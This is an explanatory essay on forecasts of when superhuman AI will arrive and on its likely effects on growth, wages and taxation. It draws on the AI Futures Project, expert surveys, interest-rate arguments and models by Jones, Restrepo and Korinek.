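A simpler model from August 2026 shows how much depends on the inputs. Lifland and colleagues start with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is the uplift now, U is the uplift that would amount to an automated coder, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

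d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's best estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates imply a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. But he also considered a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4, and an experiment that suggested a lower bound of 1.04. The staff's figure would bring the date forward to September 2027, and the lower bound would delay it until spring 2030. So forecasters can disagree by two and a half years just because they don't know how useful AI is today.

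Lifland and colleagues also set the requirement for an automated coder in two other ways, one based on time horizons and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen them.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

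*AI 2027* describes a faster timeline than its authors expected. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and other authors had later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning a roughly one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which worked with Kokotajlo and colleagues on the dates, thought early arrival less likely than they did.

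| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| December 2025 model | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

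In January 2026 many people took the later dates as a retreat. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Kokotajlo answered that the project's estimates had always been later than 2027 and were now a little later still.

The forecasts changed in April 2026 partly because of new data and partly because of judgement. After new models did well on METR's new set of tasks, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

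The ranges around the medians can be very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that one would not arrive until after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was far narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. The project also clarified that month that its dates assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. A forecast of when something will actually happen also has to account for the chance of a pause, a war or a new law.

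The November forecast, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also concerns a harder milestone, so the change is larger than the table suggests. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030 three months earlier. Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
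|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five methods aren't independent, because most of them rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data. A mistake in those sources would move several of the dates together.

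The new evidence was also very unlikely according to the project's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November, and the project calculates that METR's report implies a factor of exactly 1.7. Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose someone fully trusted the 4 per cent, and thought METR was five times as likely to report this result if the speed-up was really that large as if it was not. They should then put the chance that it was that large at only 17 per cent (0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96)).

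Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong. That is reasonable, since they had never fully trusted it and had other evidence. But they could not say why it was wrong, and warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors. If better data reduce METR's estimate to something like Ord's figure of 1.4, the dates Lifland and colleagues gave should move back.

The AI Futures Project has raised its grades for *AI 2027* over the same period. The scenario's automated coder arrives 23 months after publication. In April the project estimated that progress was running at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would put the coder's arrival at 35 months, in March 2028. In August it raised the estimate to 70 to 90 per cent, which gives a date between May 2027 and January 2028. In November it said that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario,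 but this is only one part of the scenario and doesn't mean that progress as a whole is ahead.

Forecasters can have good reason to revise their dates often. Kokotajlo moved his later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, as someone following the evidence might. Zvi complains that many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their pace. But when a median moves by three years in three months, it is too unstable to justify planning around a single year.

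### The record of expert forecasts

Experts have been wrong about AI for a long time. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they still could not.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest people but so distant that few will remember to check. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 resembled earlier ones that had failed.

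This record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident opinion, but it doesn't prove that AI will never reach human level. The early predictions would have failed even if AI were going to reach that level in 2030. Forecasts for 2027 also don't fit the old pattern, because people will soon be able to check them.

Larger surveys avoid relying on one famous person, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Besides the 69-year gap between the dates for automating tasks and automating occupations, it found that a subtler difference in wording affected the answers. Asking for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people led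 to earlier dates than asking for the chance by a particular year, although both questions are about the same belief. In a survey one year earlier, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2060, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Because the median moved by 13 years in one year, it is better evidence of how researchers felt at the time than of when machines will reach that level.

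More recent tests suggest that experts have been too cautious about what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

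The institute surveyed a newer panel in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80 per cent likely, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, not 50. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

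Forecasters who underestimate AI's benchmark scores may not be underestimating progress toward AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but that someone can hold one belief without the other. For example, someone could expect AI to pass every test and still think that test results are a poor guide to how well it would do ordinary work. The same article discusses forecasts for 2025 that were too high, so experts don't always underestimate AI progress.

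### Prediction platforms and interest rates

Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part and scores them once the answer is known. On 26 July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. These forecasts were made before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they may have changed since.

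Much of the four-year gap comes from the rules for each question. The weaker system has to pass a set of tests on a computer, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one also has to direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The 2032 date is therefore partly a forecast of robot dexterity, and an AI system could transform scientific research without meeting the stronger definition.

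Scoring forecasts for accuracy gives people a reason to be careful, but the score for a question about 2032 may come years too late for anyone to learn much from it. Accuracy on election questions may also not carry over to questions about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. It also reports that about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened, as many forecasts about AI do.

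Investors have more at stake. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that long-term interest rates reveal whether they expect AI to transform the economy. The "EMH" is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θ × g

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption they expect, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of 31 per cent, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either, so a disaster would also raise rates. Long-term rates were low in early 2023, and the three economists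 concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years.

Rates are good at ruling out certainty but poor at detecting moderate probabilities. Suppose investors think there is a chance p that, well before a 30-year bond pays out, AI will have made everyone either enormously rich or dead. In either case the payment would be worth almost nothing to them, so they will pay only (1 − p) times the usual price. The bond's yearly interest rate rises by about

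−ln(1 − p) / 30

With p at 20 per cent, the rise is only 0.7 percentage points, which government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide. Even with p at 50 per cent, the rise is 2.3 points.

The argument also depends on the gains being widely shared. If a few owners of AI companies got most of them, workers who expected to lose their jobs would save more, which would push rates down. Investors who disagree with the market may not correct it either, because a bet on interest rates could lose money for years before it paid off, and a bet on human extinction would never pay off. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors as a whole don't expect a transformation soon, but they can't show that investors are right.

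### Forecasters with something to sell

Some of the earliest dates come from companies that build AI, such as Anthropic, which predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable claim and gave it about a 6 per cent chance, but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. That estimate predates METR's assessment and might be higher now.

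Forecasting an early date can help an AI company raise money, recruit researchers and persuade politicians that it deserves special attention. Its employees have also usually joined because they believe in the technology, so they might give early dates even without a financial interest. But they see models months before anyone else. The AI Futures Project gives insiders' claims only limited weight. It reasons, sensibly, that if nobody inside the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some of them do expect it must be at least some evidence for it.

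Data from AI company insiders deserve more weight than their predicted dates. OpenAI's figures on failed research tasks, for example, are useful partly because they don't make its product look good. A company's target is also different from a forecast. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but when Sam Altman announced the goal in October 2025, he said the company might completely fail to reach it.

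Independent evaluators only partly solve the problem. METR needs Anthropic's permission to enter, and Anthropic has said it will give six of METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this as far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to offend it, although METR did say that Anthropic had understated its acceleration.

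Forecasters outside the companies also have a stake in their predictions. An organisation famous for a scenario called *AI 2027* would gain a great deal of prestige if that date proved right. In 2025 Kokotajlo was willing to publish later dates, which counts in his favour.

### Questions to ask about a forecast

A reader who comes across a date for superhuman AI could ask:

- What exactly has to happen by then, and who would judge whether it had?
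- Is the date a median, the single most likely year or an early possibility, and how wide is the range around it?
- Does it assume that nobody slows the work down?
- Which piece of evidence matters most, and do other forecasts depend on the same one?
- How far does the date move if one uncertain input changes?
- What should happen in the next year if the forecast is right, and what would make the forecaster give it up?
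- How accurate have the forecaster's earlier predictions been, and who gains if people believe this one?

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by a co-author of AI 2027, does well on several of these. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25 per cent chance of it by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. It gives reasons the date could be earlier, such as AI speeding up AI research, or later, such as a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. It doesn't say who would judge whether AI was intelligent enough for a job it wasn't yet doing.

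It also separates the date when AI could do these jobs from the date when it does half of them. It gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be shorter than ten. An office worker deciding whether to retrain would need both estimates, because even if the forecast date for AGI is correct, AI may not be doing half of these jobs until a decade later.

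## Growth, wages and the return to capital

Knowing exactly when AI would surpass people would not be enough to predict how fast the economy would then grow or whether workers would share in the gains. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The experts disagreed about the economy of 2050 mainly because they expected different effects from equally capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

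### A model of automation

Economists often describe output as the result of many tasks. In a restaurant, for example, someone has to order the ingredients, cook the food, serve it and keep the accounts. Automation means machines take over a task that people used to do.

In an early version of this model, by Joseph Zeira, growth and the share of income going to machine owners both rise as machines take over more tasks. But both stayed fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) explains this by assuming that one task is a poor substitute for another, just as a restaurant with free accounting still needs a cook.

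Suppose an economy has two equally important kinds of task. Machines do one kind and produce M, and people do the other and produce H. The formula that combined research labour with computing power in the model of AI research can combine these too. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (½/M + ½/H)

Suppose H stays at 1 while machines become more plentiful. In a competitive market, people and machines earn what one more unit of their work would add to output:

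| Machine output | Total output | Workers' income | Machine owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

Even unlimited machine output only doubles total output, because the economy still needs the tasks that people do. Workers end up with nearly all the income. Machine work becomes so plentiful that the return on each unit of it falls from 0.5 to about 0.0002 by the third row. Farming's share of the economy similarly shrank as its productivity grew quickly. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

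The result changes if machines can do both kinds of task. Suppose the machines in the third row, which can produce 100 units of work, learn to do people's tasks as well as people do. The economy then has 101 units of work, including one from people, to divide evenly between the two kinds of task, and total output rises from 1.98 to 50.5. Another 100 units of machine work would raise it to 100.5. Each unit of machine work now earns 0.5 however many there are, so investors have a reason to keep building machines. Workers' income falls from 1.96 to 0.5 because their one unit of work now adds no more to output than a unit of machine work.

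Between these two cases, a great deal depends on how much of the economy machines can take over. With σ still at 0.5, unlimited output in some tasks would raise total output by at most this much:

| Automated tasks' original share of the economy | Maximum total output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that people still do "weak links" and argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Jones points out that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive.

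### Estimates based on today's economy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is among the lowest estimates. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI cut costs by 14 per cent on tasks that made up 5 per cent of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.7 per cent.

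Acemoglu thinks even his own figure could be too high. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he says that the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while some later gains would have to come from tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

The calculation works for small changes to the existing economy, but its result depends heavily on its inputs. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Acemoglu also based his assumptions about AI's abilities on studies available by 2024, so his estimate is a poor guide to the effects of much stronger systems.

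Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A farmer who replaces a labourer with a tractor may save almost nothing at first, but the savings grow because tractors improve much faster than labourers do.

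Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. In both, automation helps produce new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The results are preliminary and depend on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

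Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even their fastest case, in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, is too slow. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will happen earlier. Coey (2025) objects instead that slow growth in total output is compatible with large gains in living standards. If AI made good legal and medical advice almost free, many people would be much better off, even though lawyers and doctors would account for a smaller share of the economy.

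### What economists expect

Most economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect little change in growth. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2030, about half a percentage point above the usual official and private forecasts. But the economists also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. They gave it a 14 per cent chance, according to the survey summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists their forecasts for the United States in that scenario:

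| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

The economists attributed about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population. Their forecasts of participation in 2050 varied widely, from 45.5 to 61 per cent even after excluding the highest and lowest tenths, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

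Growth of 3.5 per cent is surprisingly low for an economy in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, and weak links alone can't easily explain it. If AI supplied unlimited output in tasks worth 90 per cent of the economy, total output would rise tenfold, which over 25 years means growth of nearly 10 per cent a year. The economists must therefore also expect firms to adopt AI slowly, or robots and power stations to remain scarce. They mentioned adoption lags, infrastructure, demographic change and policy when explaining their main forecasts. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they might now consider the rapid scenario more likely.

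### The case for explosive growth

If machines can do every task, the economy can use its output to build more machines, which then produce more output. Aghion and colleagues show that growth is then

growth of Y = g + s × A − δ

where g is the growth of technology, s the share of output invested, A the output from each unit of capital and δ the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, and machines wear out at 5 per cent a year. If £100 of machines produces £50 of output a year, the economy grows by 7 per cent. Once better technology has doubled that to £100, it grows by 17 per cent. Growth keeps rising for as long as A does.

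Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as about ten times the usual rate in today's richest economies, or roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy doubles in under three years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They examine a dozen arguments for and against it, and find that many of those against lack numbers. For example, saying that land or energy will limit growth does not establish whether the limit is 4 per cent a year or 40. They also warn against high confidence in their estimate, partly because economic models may fail in conditions so unlike those in which economists have tested them.

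Aghion and colleagues suggest why growth might stay modest even with full automation. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and physics limits further gains. If production needs both computing and power, a superintelligent system that could not improve power stations much would soon run into the same kind of bottleneck.

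In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an explosion was approaching. He considered the key question to be how easily information can replace other inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes his simulation, in which σ is 1.25. At that value, people's tasks are no longer essential. In the two-task economy, 100 times as much machine output would then raise total output about 17-fold, rather than almost doubling it. Workers' share of income would fall from 50 to 28 per cent, but their pay would still rise more than ninefold.

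According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus tested six predictions of his model, and the data contradicted four of them. For instance, the model predicted that productivity growth would be speeding up, but it was slowing. He concluded that a singularity was not near, where "near" means before 2100.

The tests are good evidence against an explosion that was already under way, but they could miss one that starts suddenly. One of them, from Nordhaus, measures capital's share of income, which should approach 100 per cent as a singularity gets closer. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until they do almost everything, yet capital's share levels off at around one third. Nordhaus's test could therefore show no sign of a singularity for decades, even in an economy close to automating its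 last bottlenecks.

### What happens to wages

Wages can rise or fall as machines take over more tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and investment. Automation lowers pay by pushing people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises pay by making those tasks more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. If AI can eventually do every human task, wages collapse once automation is complete, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

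*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) includes a scenario in which full automation takes five years. Karger and colleagues cite one of Korinek's models, in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

New kinds of work could help, as they did when people became programmers and flight attendants. But according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu doubts that anyone yet knows where the new tasks will come from. AI might also learn a new task before many people could train for it.

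*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn in the long run if AI could do all work and computing power kept growing. Nobody would pay a person more than it cost to have AI do the same job. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs £6, the bookkeeper can't earn more than £6 an hour. The limit applies even to jobs that AI leaves to people, because an employer would automate them if pay went above it.

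Restrepo expects AI to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, which he calls "bottleneck" work. People might keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, because the economy can grow without more of it. Total output would grow with computing power, but the number of workers would not, so labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. If AI also improved technology, his formulas imply that wages would keep rising, but more slowly than output.

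Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long this could take. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion people, capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. At the pace his figures imply for 2007 to 2023, about a thousandfold in 16 years, this would take roughly 26 to 37 years. But AI could need far less computing power than a brain for the same work, and AI companies may build capacity faster than that.

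Korinek and Suh expect wages to collapse under full automation, while Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. Much of the difference comes from which earlier wages they use for comparison. In the two-task economy, workers' income falls by three quarters when machines learn the last tasks, but the resulting income of 0.5 is the same as workers earned before machines became plentiful.

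Restrepo's reason is that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so as a group they shouldn't have to accept less. He acknowledges that this argument fails if people and AI compete for other scarce resources. A community without AI would still need land and electricity, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of such resources. His result also concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though his conclusion that most income would go to the owners of computing power does not flatter AI companies.

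### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

A common reply to fears about jobs is based on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. A country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partner at making everything, because the partner has limited time and resources. Similarly, employing people could still be worthwhile even if AI were better than them at every task.

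Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or check 1,000 invoices in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or check 50 invoices. In the time it takes each of them to draft one contract, the AI system could check 10 invoices and the person could check 50, so the person should check invoices. An hour of the person's checking saves the AI system three minutes, in which it can draft five more contracts.

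So hiring the person makes sense at some wage, but that wage may be very low. If the AI system costs £40 an hour to run, three minutes of its time cost £2, and no employer would pay the person more than £2 an hour. If computing became ten times cheaper, the limit would fall to 20p an hour. Ricardo's theory does not guarantee that this wage would cover food and rent.

Even the guarantee of some work assumes that hiring costs nothing. An employer who has to spend £3 an hour supervising someone whose work is worth £2 won't hire that person. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a comparison in which advanced AI is to people as people are to ants. People might benefit from some things ants can do, but they don't hire ants, partly because they can't explain the work to them.

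The theory of comparative advantage also doesn't imply that whole occupations will be left to people. Restrepo notes that in Ricardo's example only one of the two countries has to specialise. If AI can supply far more work than people can, it will handle some of the invoices as well as the contracts, and its costs will determine the price of both.

The path to such an economy matters as much to workers as its final state. Restrepo describes two possibilities. If computing power is scarce, employers automate each task only when they can afford to, so total wages rise steadily and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, employers automate a task as soon as AI can do it. When AI suddenly gains a skill, workers who have that skill can lose much of their income at once, while people whose skills remain scarce earn more than ever.

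### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known sign of change so far is weaker employment among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put this group's employment 19 per cent below that of its peers.

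It makes sense that AI would affect beginners first, because junior staff often do the well-defined tasks that AI does best, such as writing a short piece of code to someone else's instructions. Pay in the exposed jobs rose while employment fell, which Karger and colleagues consider consistent with firms using fewer but more experienced workers.

But AI may not be the main cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted generative AI. Interest rates or a slump in technology hiring could also have hurt young workers over the same period. However, a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI soon, and a comparison of current users and non-users would miss that part of AI's effect.

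Other data suggest small effects overall. Davis found that employment in American sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable.

### Why the data cannot yet decide

Productivity figures would be better evidence about growth, but they are noisy. Suppose annual productivity growth typically varies by one percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. An average over n years then typically misses the true rate by 1/√n points. To detect an effect twice as large as this error, researchers would need about (2 / effect)² years of data:

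| AI's effect on annual productivity growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) | More than 800 |
| 0.7 percentage points (Aghion and Bunel) | About 8 |
| 10 percentage points | Less than 1 |

National productivity figures alone can never confirm an effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates. An effect of 0.7 points would also be hard to see by 2026, since only about a fifth of American firms say they use AI. The figures can rule out explosive growth today, but none of the economists discussed here claims it has started.

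The models' predictions are also similar for the early years. Jones and Tonetti's growth explosion occurs only when machines take over the last weak links, and Restrepo's results apply to an economy with far more computing power than today's. A fall in hiring for a few exposed jobs doesn't show whether those workers will move to tasks that AI can't do or whether AI will later learn those tasks too.

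The models differ most in how they connect growth and pay. If bottlenecks persist, cheaper AI should raise pay for work it can't do, such as nursing or plumbing, and total growth should stay modest. If AI is approaching full automation, growth should accelerate while pay falls in one occupation after another, including for experienced workers. Tracking young people who missed out on jobs exposed to AI would give an earlier indication of which case applies, especially if researchers recorded what work they found instead, what it paid and how long it lasted before AI could do it.

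## Taxes, ownership and competition

Current tax and social insurance systems are built around most people living from wages. Most rich countries tax wages heavily, and pensions and unemployment insurance usually depend on a record of paid work. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. A government could therefore lose tax revenue from displaced workers without collecting much from the companies whose AI replaced them.

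### Revenue when labour's share falls

Suppose a government taxes income from labour at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent. If labour gets 60 per cent of national income, revenue is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24 per cent of income. If labour's share falls to 30 per cent, revenue falls to 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 15 = 19.5 per cent. The government can keep its revenue level if national income grows by about 23 per cent (24 / 19.5), or it can raise the tax on capital:

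| Labour's share | Revenue as a share of income | Growth needed | Or capital tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | None | 15% |
| 45% | 21.75% | 10% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 19.5% | 23% | 21.4% |
| 0% | 15% | 60% | 24% |

These gaps look manageable, because national income rises by 23 per cent in a little over eight years at 2.5 per cent annual growth, and in less than one year at 30 per cent. But restoring revenue to its former level would leave nothing extra for people who have lost their wages. Schemes that depend on payroll taxes would also lose a much larger share of their revenue than the budget as a whole. If a 10 per cent tax on wages pays for pensions, its revenue falls from 6 per cent of national income to 3, so national income would have to double for the tax to raise as much as before.

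### Taxing consumption or computing power

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. They show that a constant 25 per cent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. Either way, someone with £100 can buy goods worth £80 before tax. If wages disappeared, the part that falls on wealth would still raise money. The consumption tax also doesn't discourage saving. If that person invests the £100 and doubles it, the £200 buys goods worth £160, which is again a fifth less than without the tax.

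The usual objection to a flat consumption tax is that it takes a larger share of poorer people's income, because they spend nearly all of it. Korinek and Lockwood answer this by combining the tax with an equal payment to everyone. A harder problem is that people don't pay tax on what they make for themselves. A household that owns a robot to cook, clean and mend clothes would buy fewer taxable services.

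Taxes on computing power or robots have more popular appeal, but Korinek and Lockwood think such taxes would discourage useful investment as long as people remain the main consumers. A robot tax might encourage firms to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them, though the incentive stops working once labour has lost most of its value. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that the case for taxing computing power relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

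Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, have proposed a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* favours a surcharge at the point of sale, because a country could then tax AI use within its borders even if the developer is abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use, so that the tax falls only on final consumers. This would leave out much of what companies do with AI, but an ordinary value-added tax already reaches that indirectly, through the price of what they sell.

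Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems controlled most resources and used them for purposes that involved no human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem in such an economy to harvesting a growing stock of fish, where taking too much now leaves less to take later. In their simple model, the best yearly tax on capital controlled by AI equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 per cent. If that capital grew by 30 per cent a year before tax, it would still grow by about 25 per cent a year after tax, and the revenue would double roughly every three years. The model assumes that a government could still make such systems pay the tax. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

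### How AI could concentrate ownership

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. As in the two-task economy described earlier, plentiful machines raise wages only while some work still needs people.

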